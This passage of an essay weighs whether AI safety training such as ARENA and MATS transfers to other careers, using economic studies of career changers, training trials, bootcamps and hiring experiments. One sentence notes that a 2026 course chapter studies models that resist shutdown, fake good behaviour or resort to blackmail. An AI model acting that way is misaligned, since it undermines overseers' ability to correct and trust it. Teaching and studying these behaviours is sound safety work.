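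When ARENA asked participants in its sixth round to name the most valuable thing they had gained, 14 of the 26 who answered mentioned personal connections in AI safety, 13 mentioned confidence to do safety work and 11 mentioned machine learning skills, with some mentioning more than one. In the eighth round, skills came first, with 18 mentions against 12 for connections. Safety contacts and confidence about safety work are mostly specific to the field, so a person who leaves it will probably benefit less from them than from knowing PyTorch.

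### A ranking of the skills

Software engineering is the most transferable skill people learn for technical safety work, followed in order by training and evaluating models, interpretability, mathematical alignment theory, and knowledge of the arguments about AI risk. This order is an inference from job descriptions and Lazear's reasoning, not from data on people who took these skills to other employers. Wage studies of people who change occupation don't separate the skills this finely.

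Employers far outside AI want people who can write reliable software, and *Beyond Job Titles* found a strong software component even in machine learning jobs. But ARENA mostly selects for this skill instead of teaching it. Applicants have to pass a coding test, and six of the 27 participants in the sixth round had more than a year's experience as software engineers. Programming therefore counts as a benefit of the training only for people who learned it in order to apply.

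Skill at evaluating models probably transfers better to other jobs than skill at training them. Most companies that use a language model need to know whether it works, but only some modify it, and very few train one from scratch.

The habit of checking experiments is the main part of interpretability that is useful in other jobs. In one of the 2026 ARENA exercises, participants work out why an attempt to change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity failed. Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA and wrote the new chapter, used to advise students to do the exercises without an AI assistant. He now tends to recommend that they use language models to move faster and do by hand only the exercises that seem worth it. If AI tools write more of the code, learning to notice misleading results makes up more of what students learn. That skill is useful to anyone who runs experiments on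 prices, medicines or advertisements, though students could also learn it by studying any of those subjects.

Mathematical alignment theory includes proving theorems about how an idealised agent would make decisions or learn. The mathematics is often general, but few employers outside safety research have a use for the theorems.

The arguments about AI risk come last because technical jobs at ordinary companies hardly ever require them, though they matter more in policy jobs. Even in technical safety work, they may not be what gets someone hired. One person who hires safety engineers said they were happy to take people who were rusty on the arguments, because engineers can learn these at work much more easily than coding or machine learning. Because the arguments are easier to learn, someone who leaves the field has usually lost little time on them.

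By this ranking, the skills ARENA teaches are fairly useful in other jobs. In their guide, the former participant complained that the 2025 course had "almost no content on how to align AI systems". That was a fault in a course with "alignment" in its name, but it was good for anyone who ended up in another field. The 2026 chapter covers models that resist being shut down, fake good behaviour or resort to blackmail. These topics interest ordinary employers much less, but participants study them with general tools such as fine-tuning and automatic grading.

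### Where the ranking misleads

The ranking compares skills, but a person's gain also depends on how much the training added to what they already knew. In Lazear's terms, the training is worth λ times the increase in skill A plus (1 − λ) times the increase in skill B, where λ and 1 − λ are the new employer's weights on the two skills.

A mathematician who spends two years on alignment theory and then joins a trading firm may well have better options than someone who has just learned to evaluate models, but mostly because of what she knew before those two years. Her job therefore doesn't prove that the two years were useful. Suppose the firm sets pay by giving mathematics a weight of 0.95 and alignment theory a weight of 0.05, and that she began with 200 units of mathematics and no alignment theory. The firm would have paid her 190 before the research. If she gained 100 units of alignment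 theory and no new mathematics, it pays her 195, which is only 5 more. If the research also raised her mathematics to 220, it pays her 214, and 19 of the extra 24 come from the mathematics.

An experienced machine learning engineer can have the opposite problem. Nearly everything in ARENA's first, third and fourth weeks is useful to his next employer, but he has been doing much of it for years. Suppose the course adds 10 units to his interpretability and only 1 to his engineering, which here includes ordinary machine learning. At the software company, where the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, the gain in interpretability is worth 2 and the gain in engineering 0.8. He gains more from the less transferable skill because only that one was new to him. A web developer who had never worked with language models might gain 10 units of each from the same five weeks, worth 10 in total.

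People who go back to their old industry may do better than the ranking suggests. ARENA's sixth round included people from medical technology, cybersecurity and management consulting. A medical technology company releasing a chatbot for patients would probably value an applicant who knows both medical devices and how to test a language model, though a general software company might not. HKUST's list of duties includes working with business owners to bring specialist knowledge into AI projects. This combination of skills is still rare, but people returning to their old industry already know some of the employers who want it.

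## What studies of career changers in other occupations show

Economists have tracked the pay of very large numbers of people who changed occupation, and have run randomized trials of job training. These people had not trained for AI safety, so the results apply to safety trainees only by inference. The results are also easy to misread because most studies of career changers measure skills built up over years of paid work, whereas ARENA lasts five weeks and Alice's sabbatical six months.

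### How far apart two occupations are

Task distance measures how much the tasks of two occupations differ. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, calculated it from four rounds of a German survey, each covering about 30,000 employees. The employees reported which of 19 tasks they performed, such as cleaning, repairing, teaching and planning. Gathmann and Schönberg then calculated the share of workers in each of 64 occupations who did each task. Among teachers, for example, 91% taught or trained others and about 40% corrected texts or data. Among bakers, 88% manufactured or installed something and 34% taught or trained others.

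Each occupation therefore has a list of 19 shares. If q is the list for one occupation and q′ the list for another, then

distance = 1 − Σ qⱼq′ⱼ / √(Σ qⱼ² × Σ q′ⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all the tasks. The distance is 0 when two occupations use the tasks in the same proportions, and 1 when they have no tasks in common. Here is an invented example with only three tasks:

| Occupation | Programming | Analysing experiments | Selling |
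|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research engineer | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Machine learning engineer | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Software salesperson | 10% | 30% | 90% |

The distance between a safety research engineer and a machine learning engineer is 0.05, compared with 0.64 between a safety research engineer and a salesperson. In the German data, the closest occupations were paper processing and printing, at 0.002, and the furthest apart were banking and unskilled construction work.

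The measure depends only on the proportions of tasks, not their difficulty, so a junior and a senior engineer who do the same things are at a distance of zero. It is also coarse. With only 64 occupations, a safety researcher and an ordinary machine learning engineer would probably fall into the same one. The measure can't detect the loss that Lazear's model predicts for an interpretability specialist who joins a software company, but it suggests that this move is very short by the standards of the whole labour market.

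### Where people go and how their pay changes

Gathmann and Schönberg then used German social security records on more than 100,000 employees to follow job histories from 1975 to 2001. They included only men in West Germany who had started work in or after 1975. To see whether distance mattered, they compared these men's actual moves with the moves they would have made by picking new occupations at random, with larger occupations more likely to be picked. The actual moves were much shorter. Among graduates, the most common change was between engineering and chemistry or physics. Moves also became shorter with experience, especially for graduates.

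Being good at the old job evidently counted for more when the new one was similar. The correlation between old and new wages was 0.37 among the tenth of graduates who moved to the most similar occupations, and about 0.15 among the tenth who moved to the least similar. People might choose similar occupations simply because they like the tasks, but that wouldn't explain the difference between these correlations.

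In the best-known result, Gathmann and Schönberg calculated that a graduate who loses his job after ten years in one occupation loses 12.3% of his wage if he finds work in a similar occupation, and 30.1% if he has to take a very different one. They calculated these figures from the estimated value of each kind of skill, not by averaging pay cuts that people took. They based the calculations on workers whose workplaces had closed, because those workers hadn't chosen to leave. Gathmann and Schönberg think both figures are, if anything, too low, since the calculation leaves out how well the person suited the old job.

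The 12% and 30% losses don't apply to someone who takes a five-week course and then works elsewhere, because that person hasn't spent ten years building the skills they leave behind. In the same estimates, each year in an occupation raised a graduate's pay by about 1% through skills useful only there, and by about 2.3% through skills that carry over to similar work. If study builds skill as fast as a job does, five weeks adds about 0.3% to pay, or $570 a year for someone earning $180,000. An intensive course may well teach faster than a job, but even at five times the rate, someone who never used the material would lose less than $3,000 a year.

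Alice fares worse by the same figures, because stopping work for six months means giving up half a year's growth in her existing skills, worth about 1.7% of her pay, or $3,000 a year. She also loses her salary for those months, although her studies may make up for some of the loss if her old employer wants what she learned.

Other economists think skills are less portable. In *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital*, Kambourov and Manovskii (2009) found that American workers with five years in an occupation earned 12–20% more than otherwise similar newcomers. Once they accounted for this, time with one employer or in one industry made little difference to pay. They concluded that skills are largely specific to an occupation. In an earlier version of the paper (Manovskii and Kambourov, 2004), they estimated a gain of 19% or more after ten years, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

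Part of the disagreement comes from how each pair treats a change of occupation. If researchers count every change as a complete break, skills that a carpenter could use as a cabinetmaker look useful only to carpenters. Much of what looks specific to an occupation is partly portable. When Gathmann and Schönberg added a measure of experience with similar tasks, the apparent value of time in the occupation itself fell by about a third. In the journal version of their paper (2010), they attributed up to 52% of wage growth to skills that carry over to similar tasks.

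The dispute hardly matters for a short course. Five weeks is about a fiftieth of five years, so the American figures imply a gain of 0.2–0.4% of pay, close to the German estimate. The dispute matters more to people who get a safety job, stay for several years and then leave. It also matters to engineers who give up engineering altogether, for example to work in policy, and so risk losing the value of years of earlier experience.

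### Skills that go unused

Task distance is the same in both directions, which isn't realistic. A professional negotiator who becomes a salesperson has more skill than the job requires, while a salesperson who becomes a negotiator has a lot to learn. In *Skill Mismatch and the Costs of Job Displacement*, Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold (2023) therefore measured separately how much skill the new job requires that the old one didn't, and how much skill from the old job the new one leaves unused. They expressed both in years of education and calculated them for 263 occupations from a survey of 20,000 German employees.

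They then found over 12,000 people in German records who had lost their jobs when a workplace closed between 1975 and 2010, and matched them with very similar workers who had not. The closures made people at least 11 times more likely to change occupation. Over the next 15 years, their earnings depended heavily on the kind of job they moved to:

| After the closure | Average loss of yearly earnings |
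|---|---|
| Found work in the old occupation | 8.7% |
| Changed occupation, all cases | 16.5% |
| Changed to a job that mostly required new skills | 8.9% |
| Changed to a job that mostly left old skills unused | 22.4% |

People who moved to more demanding jobs caught up with their matched counterparts within seven years, but those whose skills went unused were still behind after 15. Most of this difference remained when Neffke and colleagues reweighted the groups to have similar histories before the closure. Some of it may still be due to weaker workers ending up in worse jobs, because the records don't include everything an employer would notice in an interview.

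On this evidence, the most important factor for a safety trainee is whether the next job uses the skills they had before the training. A software engineer with ten years of experience who studies interpretability and then becomes a machine learning engineer still uses most of her old skills and needs some new ones. She resembles the group that lost 8.9%, except that her workplace did not close. If she runs out of savings and takes a job in technical support, she is closer to the group that lost 22.4%. Her unused engineering skills would then account for far more of her loss than her unused interpretability training.

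The 8.7% loss is in some ways more worrying, because these people returned to their old occupation, where their skills were as useful as before, and still earned less. Neffke and colleagues cite other research that suggests several possible reasons, including the loss of an employer who paid unusually well, the cost of searching for work and the stigma of having lost a job. Someone who resigns to study could face the same problems.

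For Alice, 8.7% would be nearly $16,000 a year. That is probably much too high, since she can choose when to leave and won't be looking for work alongside all her colleagues. But even a quarter of it, $3,900 a year, is almost seven times the $570 that five weeks of ordinary skill growth is worth. So resigning is probably a bigger risk to her pay than learning things she never uses. She could avoid most of that risk by taking unpaid leave, if her employer allows it, or by studying in the evenings.

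An occupation can also change while someone is away from it. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used skill requirements in online job ads to estimate how fast each occupation was changing. They attributed 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. New jobs in the old occupation required new skills, and workers who lacked them moved to occupations where they could still use their old skills, but for less pay.

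This gives some support to the reassurance that the time isn't wasted. If software companies now expect engineers to know how to test a language model, an engineer who learned this at ARENA is better prepared to return to software work than one who took those five weeks off, though perhaps no better prepared than one who stayed at work.

### Moving by choice

An average over all career changers combines people who left for something better with people who had no choice. People who change occupation voluntarily often earn more afterwards. Neffke and colleagues found that, after allowing for the new skills workers needed, those who went straight from one job to another had the least unused skill, those who were unemployed between jobs had the most, and those whose workplaces had closed were in between.

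The voluntary movers' skills were not necessarily more portable. In Gathmann and Schönberg's model, if skills earn the same return everywhere, people move voluntarily only when the new occupation suits them well enough to make up for the skills they lose. Suppose a chemist loses 10% of his productivity by becoming a patent examiner but is 15% better suited to the work. His pay rises by about 5% even though some of his chemistry is now useless. If he is only 5% better suited to the work, he stays a chemist and isn't counted among the voluntary movers. The pay of people who had to move is therefore better evidence of how much skill survives a move. Voluntary movers' pay is more useful for estimating how people with good options fare.

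A person who trains for AI safety and gets no offer chose to train but did not choose to be rejected. Someone who kept their job while studying can turn down a bad offer, much like a voluntary mover, but someone who resigned six months ago and has spent their savings is closer to the unemployed group. The two may have identical skills, so a difference in their later pay would be weak evidence of the course's value.

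The state of the economy matters too. In Neffke and colleagues' data, German workers tended to move to more demanding jobs in good years and less demanding ones in recessions. A trainee who gave up on AI safety in a year when few employers were hiring could therefore do badly even with useful skills.

### Trials of job training

Studies of experience can't show directly what a course does, because people who train differ from people who don't. Randomized trials address this by assigning places by lottery. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021) reviewed four sets of American trials with 6,465 participants in all. The programmes trained people for sectors such as information technology, healthcare or manufacturing. Staff screened the applicants, and the lottery took place among those who passed, so winners and losers should have been equally able and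 motivated on average.

In the WorkAdvance trials, four local organisations followed a common plan. They taught participants how to apply for jobs and behave at work, trained them for an occupation, helped them find a position and stayed in touch after they were hired. The research organisation MDRC, which evaluated the plan, reports that 2,564 people enrolled.

| Programme | Training | Gain in earnings over people who lost the lottery |
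|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance, all four organisations | 2 to 32 weeks | 14% in the second year, 11% after five to six years |
| Per Scholas, the IT provider in WorkAdvance | 15 weeks | 26% in the second year |
| Year Up, for people aged 18 to 24 | 6 months of classes, then a 6-month internship | 39% in the second year, 34% in the fifth |

These are large effects for job training, and they lasted. The estimates also count people who won a place and never took it up, so the gain for those who attended was probably larger. But one WorkAdvance organisation, St. Nicks Alliance, had little effect on earnings in the second year, which suggests that the plan alone doesn't guarantee higher earnings.

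Short courses can also raise earnings. The Wisconsin Regional Training Partnership, an association of employers and unions in Milwaukee, ran courses that lasted two to eight weeks. It was one of three programmes in an earlier trial that raised earnings by 27% to 35% in the second year. Its courses were within a few weeks of ARENA's in length, but it designed them around specific requests from employers who wanted to hire.

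The WorkAdvance programmes more than doubled the share of people working in the sector they had trained for. Katz and colleagues found that earnings rose mainly because participants got into better-paid occupations and industries, rather than because more of them had jobs. The trials are therefore good evidence that training raises earnings when it gets people into the field it was meant for. But the average gain doesn't show how much participants benefited if they ended up outside that field, as a safety trainee who works elsewhere would.

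The participants were also very different from most people who apply to ARENA or MATS. They had low incomes, few had degrees, and most were out of work when they enrolled. A cashier who becomes an IT technician can earn a quarter more by moving into a better-paid sector, but a software engineer on $180,000 already works in one and can't get the same percentage raise by learning about transformers.

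### Coding bootcamps

Coding bootcamps are short, intensive programming courses, which makes them more like ARENA than most job training is. In *Coding Bootcamps for Female Digital Employment*, Aramburu, Goicoechea and Mobarak (2021) studied a part-time bootcamp for women in Buenos Aires and Bogotá by giving a random subset of applicants a scholarship for most of the fees. The scholarship made recipients more likely to find a job in technology. Technology jobs were more likely than others to offer flexible hours and work from home, and the women in them were more satisfied.

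The trial shows that a bootcamp can get people jobs they wouldn't otherwise have had. However, the researchers collected their data shortly after the course, and the women were learning to program. ARENA's participants can program before they arrive, so they already have most of this gain.

A longer-term study, *Technology Apprenticeships and Labor Market Outcomes* (Jabbari, Palmer and colleagues, 2024), used credit bureau records to follow 2,141 applicants to LaunchCode, an American charity, for four years. LaunchCode's main course is free, runs in the evenings and takes about 15 hours of work a week for 20 weeks. Students can then do a paid apprenticeship with a local employer. LaunchCode didn't assign places by lottery, so the researchers had to estimate the course's effect in other ways.

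Their first method relies on the entrance test. Applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in, and if the score affects later income only through admission, it can take the place of a lottery. By this method, admitted applicants earned $4,365 a year less than rejected applicants after six months, but $8,831 more after four years. The second figure is probably too high, because the test measures critical thinking and problem-solving, which employers reward whether or not someone attended LaunchCode. Jabbari and colleagues reply that the scores were too modest to get many people a technology job on their own. Even if so, people with higher scores could still have earned more in other jobs.

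The second method compares rejected applicants with people who reached different stages, after weighting the groups to be similar in characteristics such as age, education, previous income and test score. After four years, people who had finished only the course earned $3,375 a year more than rejected applicants, and those who had also finished an apprenticeship earned $6,710 more. An earlier analysis, *Disaggregating the Effects of STEM Education and Apprenticeships on Economic Mobility* (2025), also attributed most of the benefit to the apprenticeship. However, employers may have chosen the more promising students, so some of the difference may have existed before the apprenticeship.

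Of the groups in these studies, the people who finished only the course most resemble someone who completes ARENA and then gets neither a fellowship nor a safety job. Their gain of $3,375 a year is a respectable return on about 300 hours of evening study that cost them no salary. The return is much worse for a student who has to stop work. Someone earning $180,000 loses about $17,000 in five weeks and would need about five years to recover it with the same yearly gain. Alice would need almost 27 years to recover her $90,000.

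Even this may be too optimistic for some trainees. Women who completed the apprenticeship earned $14,230 a year more than women LaunchCode had rejected, but men who completed it earned about the same as rejected men. The analysis covers only 15% of the people in LaunchCode's original records, mainly because many had incomplete income or job histories.

It is less clear how completing the course raised earnings. It increased the chance of a job in science or technology by only about three percentage points, but Jabbari and colleagues classified jobs by the employer's industry, so a programmer at a bank didn't count as working in technology. If skills are useful everywhere, we would expect many graduates to earn more by programming for banks, hospitals and shops. The LaunchCode figures are compatible with this but can't confirm it.

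### Retraining people whose jobs AI could do

Recent research on AI and retraining is less relevant to this question than it sounds. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) matched about 108,000 periods of publicly funded job training in the United States, from 2012 to 2023, with similar people who had received only help with looking for a job. Among people from occupations highly exposed to AI, those who trained earned about $1,470 more per quarter than those who didn't. The gain was about $1,040, or 29% less, for those who trained for another highly exposed occupation.

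"Exposed" here means that software could perform many of the occupation's tasks, so the 29% figure should not be read as a penalty for learning AI skills. The most common exposed occupations in the sample were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, according to an interview in the Harvard Gazette (2025). A person who retrains as an office clerk therefore counts as aiming for AI-intensive work, even though they learn no machine learning. The result is a reason to be wary of jobs that AI can do, which may include some of the programming jobs that safety trainees see as a fallback.

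In a revised version of their paper with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that training raised the earnings of exposed workers by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–2024. They attributed the larger gain mainly to people moving into less exposed occupations, and partly to more courses in skills that complement AI. In the 2025 version, they had also noted that gains were largest when employers were short of workers. A trainee therefore can't assume that a figure from 2023 will hold in 2027.

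Researchers disagree about whether training moves people out of work exposed to automation. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, examined over 23 million records from the same public programme between 2017 and 2023. They found that it rarely moved people into less exposed work, and that many returned to their previous field. Participants who did well mostly did so through higher pay, which may have been a recovery from an unusually bad period before they enrolled.

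The two teams measured exposure differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Hyman and colleagues account better for pay that would have recovered anyway, since their comparison group had also been looking for work and should have recovered in the same way. But caseworkers decided who could train, and may have favoured people who already had better prospects. The 2025 version also tracked earnings for only three quarters after the programme. Jacobs and Canedy's warning is more relevant to an engineer who goes back to engineering after a sabbatical, since returning to a good salary is not evidence that the time away raised it.

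That warning is especially important for well-qualified people, many of whom would cope well with a job change anyway. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* rates occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing their jobs. Of the 34.7 million Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI, 23.9 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. An engineer who finds a good job at a bank after a sabbatical may be someone who would have coped well without the training. A lottery like WorkAdvance's could show whether the training helped. ARENA could hold one among applicants close to its cut-off, but it has so few places per round that it would need several years to include enough people for a clear answer.

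## Whether technology employers recognise and pay for the skills

Training can make someone better at a job without raising their pay, because an employer first has to notice the improvement. Employers see little of an applicant's work before they hire, so they look for signals, which reveal ability without adding to it. Most training is partly a signal. ARENA teaches people to build language models, but attending it is also a signal of programming ability, because anyone who got in was probably a good programmer already.

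### What an employer can learn from a course, a paper or some code

The economist Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that a qualification can raise pay even if it teaches nothing. Suppose able workers are worth $100,000 more to a firm than other workers over the length of a job, but the firm can't tell them apart in an interview. Getting a qualification takes time and effort worth $40,000 to an able worker and $120,000 to anyone else. If the firm pays $100,000 more to people who have the qualification, able workers gain $60,000 by getting it. The others would lose $20,000, so they don't get it. The firm is then right to believe that qualified people are better workers, even though the qualification taught them nothing.

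A qualification signals ability only if less able people find it much harder to get and the employer knows this. An engineer who got into ARENA's eighth round did better than about 94% of applicants, which ought to impress people. But an employer who has never heard of ARENA sees a five-week course in London and may assume it takes anyone who pays. The engineer can put the acceptance rate on her CV and describe what she built. A BlueDot course is a weaker signal of ability because it is easier to get into. Finishing one mainly shows interest in AI safety, which a bank has little reason to pay for.

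Employers recognise a fellowship more easily if a well-known company runs it. An employer who doesn't know what MATS is will probably know of Anthropic and assume it chose its fellows carefully. Anthropic also pays its fellows, so a four-month fellowship there looks much like a research job.

A published paper shows that an applicant can finish a research project, but not how much of the work was theirs. Fellows work under experienced mentors, and a hiring manager at a software company may not be able to tell who had the ideas. A paper probably helps most with employers whose own researchers can read it.

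Code is the easiest evidence of skill for a stranger to check, because an engineer can read it without knowing anything about the programme its author attended. Some employers expect to see it. Firpo, Niemann and Danilov sent out invented job applications for their study, *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*. They left out jobs developing AI, partly because those employers usually want a GitHub account, where programmers publish their code, or scientific publications, and the researchers couldn't easily or ethically fake either.

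However, AI has made code a less reliable signal. If an AI tool cut the cost of Spence's qualification to $10,000 for everyone, everyone would get it and the firm would learn nothing from it. Something similar has happened to cover letters. When an online labour platform introduced an AI tool for writing them, access to the tool made letters match the job posts more closely and brought applicants more replies (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025). But *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and start-up investing, found that AI can either increase or decrease evaluators' mistakes, depending on how much it improves experts' applications compared with non-experts'. A folder of completed ARENA exercises is weak evidence, since the exercises are public and a language model can do many of them. A project the applicant designed and can defend in an interview is much better evidence.

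### Experiments with invented applicants

Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, recruited 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States, through an online survey platform. They showed each person 10 to 15 pairs of fictitious CVs for an office assistant, a graphic designer or a software engineer, and asked which candidate they would interview. Some CVs listed no AI skills, some listed them without a certificate, and others listed them with a certificate from LinkedIn, a university or a technology company. The AI skills on the engineers' CVs included PyTorch and building language models into applications, both close to what ARENA teaches.

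If AI skills made no difference, recruiters would have chosen each of two otherwise equal candidates half the time. They chose software engineers who only claimed AI skills about 60% of the time, and those with a LinkedIn certificate about 71% of the time. Across all three jobs, though, certificates added little to an unsupported claim. Recruiters chose candidates with the most effective certificate, from a technology company, 62% of the time, and the difference from an unsupported claim was within the margin of error. Certificates mattered more for office assistants without a degree, who benefited most from a university one, but few people who train for technical safety work are in that position.

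AI skills also helped older engineers. When choosing between software engineers aged about 60 and about 32, recruiters picked the older one only 38% of the time, but AI skills brought that close to 50%. For the older candidates, claiming the skills without a certificate helped at least as much as having one.

A person coming straight from a course should expect a smaller advantage than these figures suggest. The CVs that claimed AI skills without a certificate also described using them in earlier jobs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing PyTorch from the effect of having used it at work. Recruiters also chose between only two CVs, which makes the advantage look larger than it would be with many applicants. If one candidate with AI skills competes against 99 otherwise equal candidates without them, and recruiters keep the same three-to-two preference, that candidate's chance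 of getting a single interview place rises from 1% to about 1.5%.

The result also depended on how often recruiters used AI. Nearly 75% of those who used it at least weekly chose the engineer with AI skills, while the skills had much less effect on those who seldom used it. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute funded the study, and Microsoft gains if people believe AI skills are valuable.

In 2021, Firpo and colleagues applied for junior vacancies at 1,185 British companies, one at each, using invented applicants who had a master's degree and a year's experience. About half of the applicants, chosen at random, also listed AI skills, including an online course.

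| Type of job | Invited to interview, with AI skills | Invited to interview, without |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 16% | 7% |
| Engineering | 10% | 4% |
| Human resources | 9% | 6% |
| Finance | 3% | 3% |
| Logistics | 9% | 13% |
| Information technology | 5% | 10% |
| All jobs | 8.8% | 7.3% |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance, and so could the poor result in information technology, where each figure comes from only 100 applications. But the experiment could reliably detect only an overall difference of at least 4.2 percentage points, so AI skills may have increased invitations by as much as half without the researchers being able to confirm it.

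The applications also went out before ChatGPT (noted in the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2026), and employers may well care more about AI skills now. Even so, the experiment gives a reason to distrust surveys of recruiters. Firpo and colleagues showed the same CVs to 771 people with hiring experience, who expected the applicants with AI skills to get more invitations, but real employers did not clearly prefer them. If the recruiters surveyed in 2025 were also keener on AI skills in their answers than in their hiring, the 60% and 71% figures are too high.

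AI education may help more when it suits the applicant's main subject. Nick Drydakis sent the CVs of four economics students to more than 1,300 British firms and found that AI education improved their job prospects, according to IZA's *AI capital boosts employment prospects for economics graduates* (2024). This fits Lazear's view that the value of a skill depends on what a firm wants to combine it with.

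All these researchers varied what was on a CV, not what the applicant knew. Ali et al. (2026), in *AI Integration in Hiring*, have registered a trial that gives some applicants an AI training module before they apply for jobs. They plan to measure performance at work as well as hiring, so the trial could show whether training makes people more productive or only more attractive to employers.

### The pay in job adverts

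Stephany and colleagues cite research showing that job adverts asking for AI skills offer about 20% more pay than comparable ones. This figure compares jobs, not the same person with and without a course, so an engineer who takes ARENA shouldn't expect a 20% raise. If she did get one on a salary of $180,000, the extra $36,000 a year would recover the five weeks' pay she gave up for the course in about six months.

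People who get the better-paid jobs often have other advantages, such as a degree from an elite university or years of experience running machine learning systems. The firms may also pay all their engineers well, in which case she could earn more there in a job unrelated to AI. Suppose half of the 20% premium is pay for abilities the course doesn't teach. If the course gets her such a job, she gains $18,000 a year. If it only raises her chance of getting one by 20 percentage points, the expected gain is $3,600, a tenth of the advertised premium. The example is invented, but the result is close to the $3,375 a year that Jabbari and colleagues estimated for people who had completed only LaunchCode's programming course.

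The premium is even less informative for beginners, because many of them can't get the jobs that pay it. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour research organisation, and the training charity NPower found that employers want two to three years' experience even from early-career technology workers (NPower, 2026). Data from the consultancy PwC also show that employers are asking for more advanced skills than before in adverts for entry-level jobs (Fortune, 2026). A recent graduate who takes a machine learning course still lacks experience and has to compete for junior jobs, whereas an engineer with ten years' experience who takes the same course can apply for senior ones.

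The number of jobs on offer is harder to interpret. LinkedIn's *A New World of Work* (2026) puts overall hiring at roughly 20% below its pre-pandemic level, although more than 1.3 million new jobs had emerged worldwide. The Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior hiring staff. Among employers that had at least explored using AI, 46% said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025, while 13% said they had reduced it. According to Semafor's *Debatable*, the payments company Ramp found that firms grew their workforce by 10.2% in the two years after adopting AI, and their entry-level staff by more.

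Neither result is very reassuring. The survey counts employers, so a firm that takes on one extra trainee balances a firm that cuts 500. Ramp's figures don't show that AI caused the growth, because firms that adopt AI may already have been growing. Both results also cover the whole economy or a broad set of firms, so the market for junior machine learning engineers could be much better or much worse than they suggest.

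### How quickly technical skills lose value

Even a skill that employers pay for may lose its value before the learner has earned enough from it to justify learning it. In *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (2019), David Deming and Kadeem Noray found that American graduates in applied subjects such as engineering and computer science earn much more than others at first, but that this advantage shrinks by more than half in the first decade after university. They argue that this happens because employers in fast-changing fields keep asking for new skills. People in those fields learn something each year, but some of what they learned earlier goes out of use, while people in slower-changing jobs keep adding to what they know.

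An advantage that halves in ten years loses about 7% of its value a year. At that rate, an engineer who gained $3,375 from a course in the first year would need about six years, instead of five, to recover five weeks' pay ($17,000). If the skill lost 30% of its value each year, her gains would never total more than $11,250, so she would not recover the $17,000.

Someone who learns machine learning and then spends two years applying for safety jobs without keeping their knowledge up to date also loses about 13% of the skill's value at the slower rate, or about half at the faster one. Some parts of a course go out of date sooner than others. One of the reinforcement learning methods that ARENA taught in 2025 was already mostly out of use, but the ability to design a control experiment probably lasts much longer.

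Deming and Noray studied a period before AI could write useful programs. AI could make technical skills lose value faster, and people looking for their first job would be most likely to notice first.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. After allowing for changes that affected a whole firm, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Experienced workers' employment had stayed stable. The young workers' losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks better.

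*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, as revised in August 2026, puts the gap in young workers' employment between occupations more exposed to AI and other occupations at 19%. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* reports that their employment had fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown by 10% in the others. The gap has probably widened, but it is hard to say how fast because versions of the paper give different estimates of its earlier size. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than paying them less, so a trainee who looks only at the salaries of people with jobs would miss most of the problem.

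AI may be only part of the cause. According to InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as patterns, not as an estimate of AI's effect. Some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and the ADP gap is larger than the one in national surveys. But the gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computing occupations, so a slump in the technology industry can't be the whole explanation. It also kept growing long after interest rates had peaked. The gap is smaller after controlling for education, which is mildly good news for safety trainees, since most of them have degrees.

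The August revision reports more specifically that young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks or written procedures. More experienced workers gained in occupations that depend on practice, mentoring and repeated exposure to real situations. This is a warning for people who take courses, because much of what ARENA's exercises teach is codified. A mentored fellowship or an ordinary engineering job provides more practical knowledge.

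The researchers divided workers by age, so their results don't show what happens to a 35-year-old engineer who is new to machine learning. She is probably closer to the experienced workers than to the graduates, because she has spent years dealing with unreliable software and unclear instructions.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu use the government's monthly household survey to show that recent graduates' unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not increase significantly either.

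The two findings are compatible, because a computer science graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead is employed but isn't counted as a young programmer. Fairlie and Wu studied graduates of every subject, while a safety trainee usually wants a particular kind of job. Their results are some evidence that a trainee will find work, but we can learn little from them about whether that work will use machine learning.

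A report published in November 2026 by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US also points to weak hiring. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs.

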